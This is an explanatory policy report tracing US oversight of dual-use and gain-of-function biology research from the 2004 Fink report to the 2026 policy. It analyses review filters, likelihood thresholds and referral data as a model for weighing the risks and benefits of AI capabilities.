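# Risk-benefit review of dual-use biology research as a model for judging AI capabilities

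## Dual-use research and the US policies that govern it

Dual-use research is scientific work that people can use for good or harm. In biology, the usual example is the study of dangerous viruses. Knowing what lets a virus spread between people helps vaccine makers and health agencies prepare for an outbreak, but it could also help someone cause one. Somebody has to decide, before the experiments begin, whether to allow the work. Since 2012, the United States government has put some of the biology research it funds through a formal review for this purpose, and it has rewritten the rules several times, most recently in July 2026. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar decision when they find that a new system can do something that would help both defenders and attackers.

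In the early 2000s, a committee of the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, found no national or international body with the authority to weigh a proposed experiment's potential for misuse against its benefits before the work started. Its report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), is usually called the "Fink report" after the committee's chair, the geneticist Gerald Fink. The committee saw a danger that someone could steal pathogens from a laboratory, or use the laboratory's results and techniques to make new ones. Laws passed in 2001 and 2002 had begun to deal with theft. The rules on genetic engineering protected laboratory workers and their surroundings but did not address the misuse of knowledge.

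### What the terms cover

Almost any biology could conceivably be misused, so the policies need a narrower term than "dual use". *Dual-use research of concern* (DURC) is legitimate life-science research whose results someone could misapply, with little or no modification, to cause serious harm. The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012) gives the official definition, which narrows the term mainly through its qualifications. Reviewers judge on "current understanding" and must be able to reasonably anticipate the dangerous result. The misapplication must be direct, and the threat must be significant, with broad potential consequences for health, agriculture, the environment or national security. The definition excludes a discovery whose danger nobody could have foreseen and, presumably, one that would take years of further work to turn into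 a weapon.

*Gain-of-function research* is a far wider class, and most of it is harmless. The U.S. government's questions and answers on its funding pause (2014) apply the phrase to any modification that gives a biological agent new or enhanced activity. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025), in *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives*, describe how the phrase came to have two meanings. Molecular biologists use it for standard techniques that alter an organism to study what its genes do. In public argument it has come to mean experiments that deliberately make a pathogen more transmissible, more virulent or able to infect new hosts. A rule against gain-of-function research in the biologists' sense would stop much ordinary virology, so a workable policy has to specify which gains it covers.

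The 2017 rules used the term *enhanced potential pandemic pathogen* for a pathogen with pandemic potential that laboratory work has made more transmissible or more virulent. The 2024 policy changed the term to "pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential" and defined it more broadly. The current rules, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), bar federal funding for *dangerous gain-of-function research*. Work with a biological agent falls into this category if it seeks, achieves or runs a substantial risk of achieving any of seven listed outcomes, such as greater transmissibility or resistance to treatment, and could have "significant negative societal consequences".

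In his *Statement for the Record* to a Senate committee, Gerald Parker (2024), who once commanded the US Army's infectious-disease research institute, counts five successive names for roughly the same worry. The list of worrying outcomes has changed less. The seven listed in 2026 are the seven effects in the 2012 policy, in the same order and nearly the same words, and most of them go back to seven "experiments of concern" in the Fink report. Parker recalls that people in the field nicknamed those experiments the "Seven Deadly Sins".

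*Biosafety* covers the practices and containment that prevent unintentional exposure to a pathogen or its escape. *Biosecurity* covers the protection of pathogens, materials and information against theft, misuse and intentional release. The two require different remedies. Better containment makes an escape less likely but does not prevent misuse of a published method, and withholding a paper does not protect laboratory staff from accidental exposure. The evidence also differs, because a reviewer can count the accidents in a laboratory's record, while an estimate of misuse depends on the intentions and skills of people the reviewer does not know.

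US policy has shifted back and forth between these two worries. The 2012 policy aimed to limit misuse of the knowledge and products of research. Two years later, accidents at federal laboratories led the government to pause funding for some gain-of-function work. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024) describes how the 2024 policy addressed both worries. A single decision on a project therefore had to cover misuse and accidents, which have different causes.

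### From the Fink report to the 2026 policy

The Fink committee wanted a light review system that relied mostly on existing institutions. A researcher would tick a box on a form if a project seemed to fall into one of the seven classes. The institution's biosafety committee, which already reviewed genetic engineering, would then weigh the benefits against the dangers and pass hard cases to an expanded national committee and possibly to the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of biomedical research. The Fink committee insisted on review at this early stage because a paper's contents may already have circulated through conferences and private conversation by the time it reaches a journal. For publication, it preferred self-governance by scientists and editors because it thought vague categories of sensitive information would scare researchers away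 from useful biodefense work.

It also recommended a standing advisory board, and the government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). The first members were sworn in at the board's meeting on June 30, 2005. The NSABB gives advice on request and makes no decisions, but Parker traces much of the later policy to three of its reports, from 2007, 2016 and 2023.

| Date | Step | What it did |
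|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Fink report | Proposed review of seven classes of experiment before they begin |
| 2005 | NSABB | Gave the government a standing board to advise on dual-use research |
| 2012 | Federal DURC policy | Told agencies to find and review DURC in the work they fund or conduct |
| September 24, 2014 | Institutional DURC policy | Gave universities and other institutions their own part in the review |
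| October 17, 2014 | Funding pause | Stopped new money for certain work on influenza, MERS and SARS viruses |
| January and December 2017 | 2017 framework | Set up department-level review of enhanced potential pandemic pathogens and ended the pause |
| May 6, 2024 | DURC and enhanced-pathogen policy | Merged and widened the earlier rules, with effect from May 6, 2025 |
| May 5, 2025 | Executive Order 14292 | Told agencies to revise or replace the 2024 policy and suspended funding for dangerous gain-of-function research |
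| July 20, 2026 | Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research | Bars that research from federal funding and creates one federal panel to review borderline proposals |

Much of this sequence was a response to events. The 2012 policy came during a dispute over two bird flu papers, the pause followed the laboratory accidents, and, in Parker's account, COVID-19 reopened the debate. He calls the resulting system expansive but fragmented. The Congressional Research Service found no overarching statute on laboratory biosafety and biosecurity, only a legally binding program for a specified list of pathogens and toxins. The policies in the table bind researchers mainly because agencies write them into grants and contracts, so they mostly don't cover privately funded work. The 2026 policy acknowledges in a footnote that stopping dangerous gain-of-function research nationwide would take further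 legislation.

The largest change over the two decades is the move to prohibit some research. In its National Academies report, the Fink committee considered and rejected forbidding certain areas of research, preferring better communication between scientists and government, with more oversight. The 2026 policy holds that the benefits of some research clearly do not outweigh the risks and that nobody should do it "in any circumstance". It keeps review for proposals that might fall into this forbidden class, to make sure that they do not.

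The two latest policies have little track record. Gillum and colleagues write that the president rescinded the 2024 policy, while *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework*, the web page of ASPR, the federal preparedness office, says that agencies were to revise or replace it. Either way, the order came one day before the policy was due to take effect. For the successor policy, NIH's notice of July 28, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), kept all potentially dangerous gain-of-function projects on hold until NIH had set its own requirements. Evidence about how such reviews turn out in practice therefore comes mostly from the rules of 2012 to 2017.

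### Why AI researchers ask the same question

The 2026 policy leaves most purely computational biology alone. Its only direct provision on AI instructs the White House science office to convene a group to monitor developments where biology and AI meet. The deeper connection to AI is *differential technological development*, the strategy of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. A government that cannot stop a technology may still be able to influence which parts of it arrive first. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) describes a strong version, which would delay advanced AI, advanced nanotechnology and synthetic biology while funding research on AI safety and biosafety, but says the necessary coordination may be hard to achieve. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) applies the idea within AI, proposing an international laboratory that would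 favor designs people can interpret and keep within bounds, and would restrict the training of today's opaque models. It notes that there is little empirical evidence so far for the designs it favors.

Either plan requires somebody to sort technologies into protective and dangerous ones, but whole fields are hard to sort this way. Synthetic biology is on the list of things to delay, yet vaccine developers depend on it. A more workable unit is the *AI capability*, meaning a kind of task that an AI system can perform at a stated level under stated conditions. One such capability, finding flaws in software, helps owners repair their programs and intruders break into them. Whether it does more good than harm depends on who can find the flaws first and how fast the repairs spread.

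That dependence on timing gives some AI researchers hope. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) suggests that the developers with the most computing power, who tend to have the strongest models, could use their lead to detect and block attacks by people with weaker ones. The paper makes an exception for specialized models that predict how viral proteins interact with a host. These could help a weapons program without much computing power, so in biology the defenders may have no lead to use.

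*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is more pessimistic. It argues that if advanced AI is widely available and deterrence does not work, defenses must hold against every weapon of mass destruction, and some future technologies may be much easier to turn into weapons than to defend against. This is a good argument against relying on defense alone, but a weaker one against sorting capabilities, because a capability that makes people safer from cyberattacks still does so if they remain vulnerable to biological attacks.

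*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) makes a more optimistic case about science as a whole. It argues that a discovery takes long experimentation to become a usable technology, and that new capabilities start out expensive and get cheaper. The atomic bomb project, for example, employed about a thousandth of the American workforce at its peak. Small groups that want to do harm also struggle to assemble the specialists that frontier science requires. The paper concludes that permanently faster science would be a net gain for safety. That conclusion depends on expertise being scarce, so an AI system that supplies expertise on request would weaken it.

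### Net effect on risk

These arguments all concern the same quantity. The *net effect on risk* of a research project or an AI capability is the expected harm with it minus the expected harm without it:

net effect = E[harm if it goes ahead] − E[harm if it does not]

Here E stands for expected value, which is the harm in each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over all outcomes in a fixed period. A positive result means that the project or capability raises risk.

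Some invented numbers illustrate the definition. Suppose the next ten years carry a 10 percent chance of a natural pandemic that would kill a million people, or 100,000 expected deaths. A proposed experiment would lead to a better vaccine and cut that figure by 2 percent, or 2,000 deaths. It would also add a 1-in-10,000 chance of a laboratory accident and a 1-in-20,000 chance of deliberate misuse, either of which would kill ten million people. The accident risk adds 1,000 expected deaths and the misuse risk adds 500. The net effect is 1,500 − 2,000 = −500, so the experiment lowers risk. If the chance of an accident is instead 1 in 5,000, the net effect is +500 and the experiment raises risk.

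The result depends just as heavily on what would happen without the experiment. Suppose, with the original odds, that a safer method would yield a vaccine three-quarters as effective. Expected deaths are then 98,500 without the experiment and 99,500 with it, so the experiment now adds 1,000 expected deaths. In its announcement of the funding pause (2014), the U.S. government said that reviewers must ultimately compare gain-of-function experiments with potentially safer approaches. Much of the scientific dispute is about that comparison. Gillum and colleagues report that some critics think safer substitutes could deliver many of the promised benefits, while virologists answer that substitutes often fail to reproduce how the real virus infects its host, persists and provokes a response.

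The effect of refusing an experiment also depends on what others would do. If a laboratory abroad would do the same experiment next year, refusing it at home changes little. For this reason, the Fink committee warned that American oversight would provide little protection unless other countries adopted it.

Nobody can observe the net effect directly, because the government either funds the experiment or doesn't. If it does and ten years pass without a catastrophe, that is the expected result whether the odds of one were 1 in 10,000, 1 in 5,000, or zero. If it refuses, no record will show whether the experiment would have led to a vaccine. Medicine deals with this problem by comparing treated patients with untreated ones, but a pandemic reaches everybody and leaves no untreated group. Even after a pandemic, it may remain unclear whether research caused it. Parker says only that the virus behind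 COVID-19 "may have emerged" from a research accident, and its origin is still in dispute.

Reviewers have estimates instead, and some of these improve with time. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models a developer who can learn how dangerous a technology is by developing it further, which can't be undone, or by waiting, which postpones the benefits. Holding back now keeps open the option of stopping later if the technology proves too dangerous. The value of that option depends on how much the developer can learn by waiting. In a few years, reviewers may learn a good deal about accident rates in laboratories, or about how quickly software owners repair a known flaw, but they will learn much less about the chance that someone tries to start a pandemic.

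## What brings a project under review

Estimating a project's net effect on risk takes experts and time, and most biology is too harmless to justify either. Each version of the US policy therefore begins with a filter, a set of conditions that determines which projects need a full review. Too narrow a filter lets dangerous projects skip review, but widening it can delay harmless work. Between 2012 and 2026 the government wrote four filters, which differ mainly in how much they rely on named pathogens and how much on judgment about what an experiment might produce.

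### Fifteen agents and seven outcomes

The 2012 policy covered 15 high-consequence agents and toxins and seven categories of experiment, according to the White House's *Strengthening Safety and Security across the U.S. Life Sciences Research Enterprise*, which announced the companion rules for universities in 2014. A project had to involve one of the agents or toxins and aim at one of the seven outcomes. It also had to meet the general definition of DURC, according to a summary by Health Research, Inc. (2015), a nonprofit that works with New York State's health department. Applying that definition required judgment, but only for projects that had already met the first two conditions, which a researcher could check in minutes.

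The federal rules covered a project only if it matched both lists. A new diagnostic test for bird flu was not covered because it involves a listed virus but doesn't make it more dangerous. An experiment that made an unlisted virus more transmissible was not covered either, which was the obvious weakness. On its web page about the 2014 policy, the U.S. government acknowledged that research beyond the listed scope may also be DURC. Institutions could choose to review such work.

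The choice of agents made this weakness worse. *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, notes that all 15 were also *select agents*, the pathogens and toxins whose possession, use and transfer are federally regulated. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which keeps the list of select agents that threaten human health, did not add SARS-CoV-2 when COVID-19, the disease it causes, arrived. Officials told GAO that listing the virus would have obstructed the response. Laboratories would have had to report every patient sample in which they found it, and only registered laboratories with background-checked staff could have manipulated it to develop treatments. The law allowed exemptions for at most 60 days, but the pandemic lasted for years. SARS-CoV-2 was too common for a list meant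 for rare and closely guarded agents, and because the DURC policies covered only 15 select agents, they did not cover it either.

In April 2021 CDC learned of planned research that could enhance SARS-CoV-2, but only because an official at a research institution volunteered the information. That November, CDC added a narrower entry to the list, covering certain hybrids of SARS-CoV-2 and the 2003 SARS virus. In October 2022 researchers at Boston University posted results from an experiment of the same general kind, using a hybrid of two SARS-CoV-2 strains. GAO points out that the new entry did not apply to this hybrid because it contained nothing from the 2003 virus.

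### A definition in place of names

In 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) added a filter that used no list. Its framework directed funding agencies to refer any proposal "reasonably anticipated to create, transfer, or use" an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. A pathogen had pandemic potential if it was likely both to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to be highly virulent. The framework excluded pathogens as they occur in nature, however dangerous, along with surveillance and vaccine development. It ran alongside the DURC policies, so a project could fall under both.

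Such a definition can cover a pathogen that nobody thought to list, if reviewers know enough about it. GAO describes an NIH grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a nonprofit research group, to study the risk that SARS-like coronaviruses would emerge from bats. NIH officials gave two reasons why the grant fell outside the framework. The first was that nobody had shown that the novel bat viruses could infect humans, so they did not count as potential pandemic pathogens. The second was that NIH did not expect the experiments to make the viruses more virulent or transmissible in humans. The first reason is weaker because it relies on missing evidence, and nobody has yet tested a newly discovered virus.

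### The two categories of 2024

The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) used a list to bring one class of research under review and a definition to bring in another.

*Category 1* kept the structure of the DURC policies, with a listed agent, a listed outcome and a judgment that the project meets the DURC definition. The list of agents grew from 15 entries to about 90. It included every select agent, every pathogen in Risk Group 4, NIH's highest hazard class, and most of those in Risk Group 3. SARS-CoV-2 was now listed. A footnote excluded several Risk Group 3 pathogens, including HIV and the tuberculosis bacterium. The number of outcomes rose from seven to nine only because three of the old ones were each split in two, while a fourth, the revival of extinct pathogens, moved to Category 2.

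*Category 2* covered any pathogen that an experiment could reasonably be expected to turn into a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential, and it had no agent list. There were four routes to that result: greater transmissibility in humans, greater virulence in humans, better evasion of human immunity, or the making, use or transfer of an extinct pandemic pathogen or one already enhanced. The definition applied to the end product "regardless of its progenitor agent", so a virus with no known ability to infect people could bring a project under review if the work might give it that ability. The severity condition was also looser than in the 2017 framework, which had required high virulence. A pathogen now had to be likely to cause "moderate to severe disease".

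Reviewers would have had to judge which pathogens have pandemic potential. The U.S. government's *Implementation Guidance for the United States Government Policy for Oversight* (2024) uses an effective reproduction number above one as a benchmark for uncontrollable spread. This means that each infected person infects more than one other on average under current conditions, including immunity and available treatments. A virus can therefore gain or lose its pandemic status without any genetic change. The guidance counts the original SARS-CoV-2 as a pathogen with pandemic potential in early 2020 but not in May 2024. It does not count Ebola virus in its natural form because no outbreak has grown into a pandemic, even though outbreaks typically kill more than 30 percent of those with the disease. It also excludes H5 and H7 bird flu viruses, which rarely pass between people. A year earlier, GAO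 had called highly pathogenic bird flu a pathogen with pandemic potential.

The guidance also includes hypothetical projects, and one shows that two studies in the same laboratory could be classified differently. A researcher plans two studies of yellow fever virus, which is on the Category 1 list. The first, on how the virus might escape the existing vaccine, falls in Category 1. The second is on how the virus might resist experimental drugs, and the university's committee may decide that it falls outside Category 1 because no drug is approved for yellow fever.

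### No list in 2026

In June 2025, after the executive order had displaced the 2024 policy, NIH used an interim definition, which the University of Maine reproduced for its researchers. The definition covered work on an infectious agent or toxin that could cause disease by making the agent more harmful or more transmissible. NIH suspended some tuberculosis projects that year, although the 2024 policy had deliberately left the tuberculosis bacterium off its list.

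The U.S. Government's policy of July 2026 made the absence of a list permanent, describing the change as a shift from a "list-based approach to a risk-based approach". *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026), written for a federation of biology societies, explains this as a move from regulated pathogens to the potential consequences of research. The policy covers research with any "biological agent", which includes any microorganism, infectious material or biological toxin that can harm a person, animal or plant, or spoil food, water or equipment. *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research and Restricts Certain International Projects* (Baer, 2026), a law firm's note to clients, also reads the policy as covering any biological agent.

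Because the starting point is so broad, most of the narrowing has to come from the test of "significant negative societal consequences". The 2026 policy defines these as an event with "a substantially negative outcome" for public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. Its examples include a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system and a loss of trade in a farm commodity. Smaller harms in several sectors, including tourism, hunting and fishing, can add up to a significant one. "Significant" means little more than "substantial" here, because the policy sets no threshold for deaths, patients or dollars.

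The consequence test applies to two classes of research. The policy bars funding for a project that seeks a listed outcome or runs a substantial risk of one, and requires review of a project that only "could potentially result in" one. Whether the government can fund a project now depends on the boundary between the two classes, which the American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) called "ambiguous as written". A footnote makes the boundary less clear still, because it calls for weighing a project's contribution to medical countermeasures against its possible harm, so a project's class depends partly on its benefits.

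Dropping the list means that new viruses are covered as soon as they are discovered, as SARS-CoV-2 was not. But every researcher now has to make a judgment that most could previously settle by checking the list. Under the 2024 guidance, scientists had nothing to report if their agent was not on the list and they did not expect to produce a pandemic pathogen. The 2026 policy requires an evaluation of all life-science research at institutions that receive federal life-science money. ASM objects to combining broad definitions with high penalties. Researchers who fear making a mistake may flag harmless projects or avoid the field, though it is too early to know how many will.

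Another advantage of lists is that their mistakes are public. Anyone could read the DURC policies and see that SARS-CoV-2 was missing, whereas a researcher who misapplies a definition may leave the mistake in an unread file. The 2024 combination of a list for familiar agents and a definition for the rest therefore looks more sensible, but it did not operate long enough for anyone to find out. AI developers who set capability thresholds must similarly choose between naming dangerous tasks in advance and describing the harm they want to prevent.

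### How likely is "reasonably anticipated"?

No scientist can promise that an experiment will not produce a dangerous result, so each policy also has to set how likely such a result must be to bring a project under review. From 2012 to 2024 the official phrase was "reasonably anticipated". It mattered most in the 2017 framework, which did not first limit review to a list of agents.

GAO found in 2023 that the framework contained no standard for the phrase. HHS had pointed readers to examples in the NSABB's 2016 report, but these repeated the definition without making it more specific. One expert GAO consulted said some people could take the phrase to mean "more likely than not" and others "certain." If it meant certain, hardly any experiment would need review, since scientists rarely run one whose result they already know.

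The officials who applied the phrase disagreed about whether it was a problem. HHS and CDC officials accepted that it left room for subjective interpretation and that more clarity would help, while NIH officials called the criteria well defined. Yet NIH's own infectious-disease institute had written separate instructions telling staff to err on the side of inclusion, which GAO took as a sign that the criteria needed clarifying. The ambiguity was serious because HHS could review only the proposals that a funding agency referred, so it would never see a project if the agency read the phrase too strictly. GAO recommended a documented standard, and HHS neither agreed nor disagreed.

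The 2024 policy defined an outcome as reasonably anticipated if scientists with relevant expertise would generally expect it to occur "with a non-trivial likelihood". They don't need high confidence, but the definition excludes results that are "technically possible, but highly unlikely". Under the guidance, the outcome need not be the most likely one or have a probability above 50 percent. In the guidance's example, a pandemic flu experiment that experts expect to weaken the virus goes to Category 2 review because it could also make the virus more transmissible. Researchers need not poll their colleagues, but they must consider how a range of experts would judge the work, which guards a little against optimism about their own projects.

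This ruled out both readings the expert had described to GAO, but it left the lower end open. The boundary lies somewhere between a "non-trivial" chance and a "highly unlikely" one, and the policy does not specify whether that is one in ten or one in a thousand. A single cutoff for likelihood is also poorly suited to reducing expected harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an experiment has a 1-in-1,000 chance of producing a pathogen that would kill ten million people if it escaped, and that the chance of escape is also 1 in 1,000. The expected toll is 0.001 × 0.001 × 10,000,000 = 10 deaths. A second experiment has an even chance of producing a pathogen that would kill a thousand people, with the same chance of escape. Its expected toll is 0.5 × 0.001 × 1,000 = 0.5 deaths. The first experiment's expected toll is twenty times higher, but reviewers could dismiss its outcome as highly unlikely.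 The guidance comes closer to this reasoning in its flu example, which mentions the high consequences of a release, but it does not make the required likelihood depend on the size of the harm.

The 2026 policy reuses the 2024 wording almost exactly, but attaches it to a different phrase, "has the potential". The reviewed class is research that "could potentially result in" a listed outcome, which presumably means the same thing. For the prohibited class, the policy uses "substantial risk" without defining it. A substantial risk must be greater than a non-trivial one, because otherwise all research in the reviewed class would be prohibited, but the policy does not specify how much greater. The term could refer to probability alone, or it could include a small probability of something terrible, as "risk" often does. The policy directs agencies to set review standards in their own guidance.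 That could settle the meaning, but agencies could reach different readings if the White House does not hold them to one.

### Research done only on a computer

All four filters concern work with physical agents. Biologists increasingly use software, often with AI, to design proteins and predict the effects of mutations, which they can do without handling a pathogen. This is usually called *in silico* research.

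The 2024 U.S. government policy did not cover the development of computational models, but section 6.2.2 encouraged institutions to voluntarily oversee work on models that could directly enable someone to design a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential or a new biological agent or toxin. This advice applied regardless of who funded the research. Institutions were advised to assess the benefits and risks, decide whether the work should go ahead, and plan how to share the results and data. The guidance listed full, partial and no publication as possible responses. It also said that best practices for the field were still being developed, which may explain why the advice was voluntary.

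The 2026 policy applies when a proposal includes plans to create or modify, in the laboratory, an agent that came out of computational research and would meet the definitions. It does not prohibit purely computational work, even work that designs "novel forms of biological agents", unless the work involves an entity of concern (a country, institution or person that the government has named as a security concern). That exception depends on who does the research, not on the model's capability. The policy does not repeat the 2024 advice on assessing dual-use models.

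The policy sets no deadline for the interagency group assigned to monitor biology and AI, and gives it no power to restrict anything. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the policy alludes to the risks of AI but does not call for a ban on its use in hazardous projects.

There is a reasonable case for not reviewing designs, since a design on a computer cannot infect anybody and the same software helps people develop vaccines and drugs. But waiting to review the physical work is reliable only if the policy covers whoever does that work. A federally funded group can publish a model that a privately funded or foreign laboratory later uses to make something dangerous. The group would have faced no review, and the laboratory might face none either.

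### Three projects under four filters

Three hypothetical projects illustrate these differences. The first is a study of which changes would help bird flu spread between mammals, including people. The second is routine genetics on the tuberculosis bacterium to learn what its genes do. The third uses software to design new proteins but does not make them. The table assumes that all three have federal funding and involve no entity of concern.

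| Project | 2012 and 2014 | 2017 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird flu transmission | Inside: listed virus and listed outcome, if judged to be DURC | Inside, if the work could produce an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen | Inside: Category 2 | Barred from funding, if it could have significant consequences |
| Routine tuberculosis genetics | Outside: not a listed agent | Outside, unless the work could produce an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen | Outside Category 1, because the list omits it; Category 2 very unlikely | Uncertain: depends on possible outcomes and consequences |
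| Computer-only protein design | Outside: involves no listed agent | Outside: creates no pathogen | Outside; voluntary assessment if the model could enable the design of a dangerous agent | Not prohibited |

The bird flu study is flagged under every filter. GAO records that HHS reviewed two real projects on highly pathogenic bird flu under the 2017 framework, and both went ahead. The 2024 guidance lists changes that would help H5 or H7 viruses spread between people as a reason for Category 2 review. Under the 2026 policy, nobody needs to estimate how likely the study is to succeed, because the study "seeks" greater transmissibility. It becomes ineligible for federal funding if reviewers agree that the resulting virus could cause significant harm and that the benefit for countermeasures does not change their conclusion.

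The filters differ most on the tuberculosis project. The first three don't send it to review, two of them because the bacterium is not on a list. Under the 2026 policy, the project is in scope by default because the bacterium is clearly a biological agent, and the researcher has to argue for excluding it. The policy's seven outcomes include resistance to treatment and an increase in harmful effects. A geneticist who expects the altered bacteria to be weaker than the original might judge the likelihood of both to be trivial, while a more cautious colleague could read the same proposal and send it to review. The policy has no list of examples to settle the disagreement, whereas the 2024 guidance worked through cases that did and didn't need review.

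The protein project is not subject to mandatory review at any point, whether its software designs a better laundry enzyme or a new toxin. Only the voluntary advice of 2024 distinguished between these uses. Under the 2026 policy, if the researchers ask for federal money to make the toxin, their request is reviewed or refused.

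## Who identifies, reviews and decides

Suppose a university virologist asks NIH to fund a study of an animal flu virus. The study might make the virus spread more easily between people, though that is not its aim. Someone has to notice that possibility and judge how serious it is before NIH decides whether to fund the study. The 2017, 2024 and 2026 rules divide this work differently, but all depend heavily on people who want the project to go ahead.

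### One proposal under three sets of rules

The 2017 column of this table follows the account in GAO's 2023 audit, and the other two follow the policies of those years.

| Who | 2017 framework | 2024 policy | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | No formal part in the referral | Flags work that may be in Category 1 or 2 | Signs a statement for every proposal |
| University | Approves the work through its own committees | Confirms the category, assesses risks and benefits, drafts safeguards | Certifies the researcher's statement, assesses risks and benefits, drafts safeguards |
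| Funding agency | Decides whether to refer the proposal | Checks the university's classification | Checks the statements and looks for missed cases |
| Reviewers above the agency | HHS group advises | Department's panel advises on Category 2 | One federal panel advises |
| Final decision | Funding agency | Senior official | Funding agency, which may not fund prohibited work |

The virologist knows the project best and has the most to lose from a review. Under the 2017 framework, the search for risky proposals began at the funding agency, although the DURC policies separately required researchers to identify work that might be DURC. Under the U.S. government's 2024 policy, the virologist would have made the first assessment, and the university's committee had to act only if that assessment was positive. The funding agency could still query any proposal, but if the virologist had overlooked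 the danger, the proposal would have reached the agency unflagged. The U.S. government's 2026 policy requires a signed statement whether or not the project falls within the reviewed class, so a researcher can no longer keep a project out of review just by not mentioning the risk. A signed statement that the project falls outside the class is called a *negative attestation*.

At the university, a committee of at least five people called the *institutional review entity* assesses the research. A university can stop a project, but its committee's approval binds nobody. According to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), NIH officials said they would not fund a proposal that the institution's committee had not approved. The 2024 policy allowed a university to use its existing biosafety committee, use a neighboring institution's or hire a commercial one. Members had to step aside if they were involved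 in the project or had a direct financial interest in it. The 2026 policy bars any conflict of interest with the research under review and encourages universities to include local residents. Neither policy removes the university's interest in winning the grant or the awkwardness of ruling against a colleague.

The 2024 policy also required universities to let researchers appeal a finding that their work was in scope. It provided no appeal against a finding that work was out of scope, though the funding agency could overrule it. Local committees may soon have more to do, because NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to extend the agency's biosafety rules from genetic engineering to all biohazards and to strengthen the biosafety committees, which universities may also use for dual-use review. The comment period closed on October 19.

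Under the 2017 framework, NIH's infectious-disease institute made the funding agency's most important decision, which was whether to refer a proposal to HHS. It made every referral that GAO had found by September 2022. A program officer, who manages grants, looked for proposals that might qualify, and an institute committee decided which ones to send. The institute therefore chose which of the projects it wanted to fund would face outside review. White House guidance had suggested placing such reviews in offices that don't report to the head of the body proposing to fund the work. The HHS group met that condition more clearly than the institute's own screening committee. A committee drawn from several NIH offices and institutes screened experiments by NIH's own scientists, but NIH did not explicitly require it to look for enhanced potential pandemic pathogens until September 2022.

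If the institute referred the virologist's proposal, a group of HHS officials would assess it and make a recommendation that did not bind NIH. HHS officials told GAO that this was because the National Security Council had determined, while the White House was drafting its 2017 guidance, that only the funding agency could award money or attach conditions to it. NIH could in principle have funded a project that the group opposed, but it had to report its decision to the group and to the White House science office, which made ignoring the advice embarrassing.

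The U.S. government kept the advisory model in 2024 but raised the rank of the person deciding. For Category 1, a member of the senior executive service or someone above that rank would decide. Category 2 required either an official at or above the level of assistant secretary or one with legal responsibility for making awards, and the latter could have left the decision inside the funding agency. In either category, the risky experiments could not start until the agency had found that the benefits justified the risks and had approved a *risk mitigation plan*, the changes and safeguards on which permission depends.

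Under the U.S. Government's 2026 policy, the new federal panel makes a "final recommendation" to "inform the funding agency's decisions". The policy does not specify what happens if the agency disagrees. An agency cannot lawfully fund prohibited research under the policy, but the panel's main job is to determine whether a borderline project is prohibited, and the disagreement would be about that. The sensible reading is that a negative recommendation stops the project, and the agencies' guidance ought to state this.

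For more than a year, it was unclear which of these procedures applied. After the executive order of May 2025 displaced the 2024 policy, the Congressional Research Service (2025) could not determine whether the older rules still governed the research that the new ones were meant to cover. The 2026 policy ended the uncertainty by replacing all of them.

### Four referrals

Few projects went through the whole process. NIH officials told GAO that between December 2017 and June 2024 the agency supported about 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the 15 agents and toxins in the DURC policies. From 2018 to July 2025, NIH referred four projects to HHS for department-level review. Researchers changed three, or dropped parts of them, to make them acceptable for funding, and the fourth was not funded.

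Two of the four were bird flu projects that NIH had first funded in 2013. The 2014 pause interrupted them, and HHS reviewed them in 2018 so that they could continue. That apparently leaves two new proposals in seven and a half years. By comparison, NIH had identified 21 projects with experiments subject to the pause.

Dividing the four referrals by the hundreds of projects that NIH supported would produce a rate that means little. The larger figure counts projects by the agent they use, so it includes diagnostic tests and other work that does not enhance a pathogen. It can also count a five-year project five times, and it leaves out work on pathogens that were not on the DURC list but could still fall under the 2017 framework. NIH had a good deal of work with dangerous agents to screen, but the figure does not show how many of those projects should have gone to HHS.

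One explanation for the low number of referrals is that researchers changed risky proposals before they were referred. After screening a proposal, NIH's infectious-disease institute let the researchers choose between going to department-level review, modifying or removing the risky part, and submitting a new proposal. Most people who want a grant soon would consider the second option. The researcher in the third referral, on influenza, also chose safer work. The HHS group had found the proposal acceptable with added safeguards, but NIH funded it only after it was revised to use methods that did not involve enhanced pathogens. If many researchers made such changes before a referral, the review prevented risky work that never appeared in its caseload.

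The less flattering explanation is that NIH failed to refer work it should have. The phrase "reasonably anticipated" was vague enough to allow this. GAO did not identify any proposal that NIH had wrongly withheld, but it complained that HHS could not know whether there were any. There may also have been little such research to refer. CDC told GAO that it had received no funding requests for work on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, FDA said that it had funded none, and ASPR's policy is to turn down gain-of-function proposals.

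The public record is not enough to distinguish these explanations, but NIH's files probably are. The most useful data would be the number of proposals that program officers flagged and what happened to each. If researchers were altering their work early, there would be many flags, and the later drafts would lack the enhancement that had prompted them. Few flags would mean either that researchers proposed little risky work or that program officers missed it. To find out which, scientists from outside NIH could re-examine a random sample of funded proposals that NIH had not referred, without knowing NIH's decisions.

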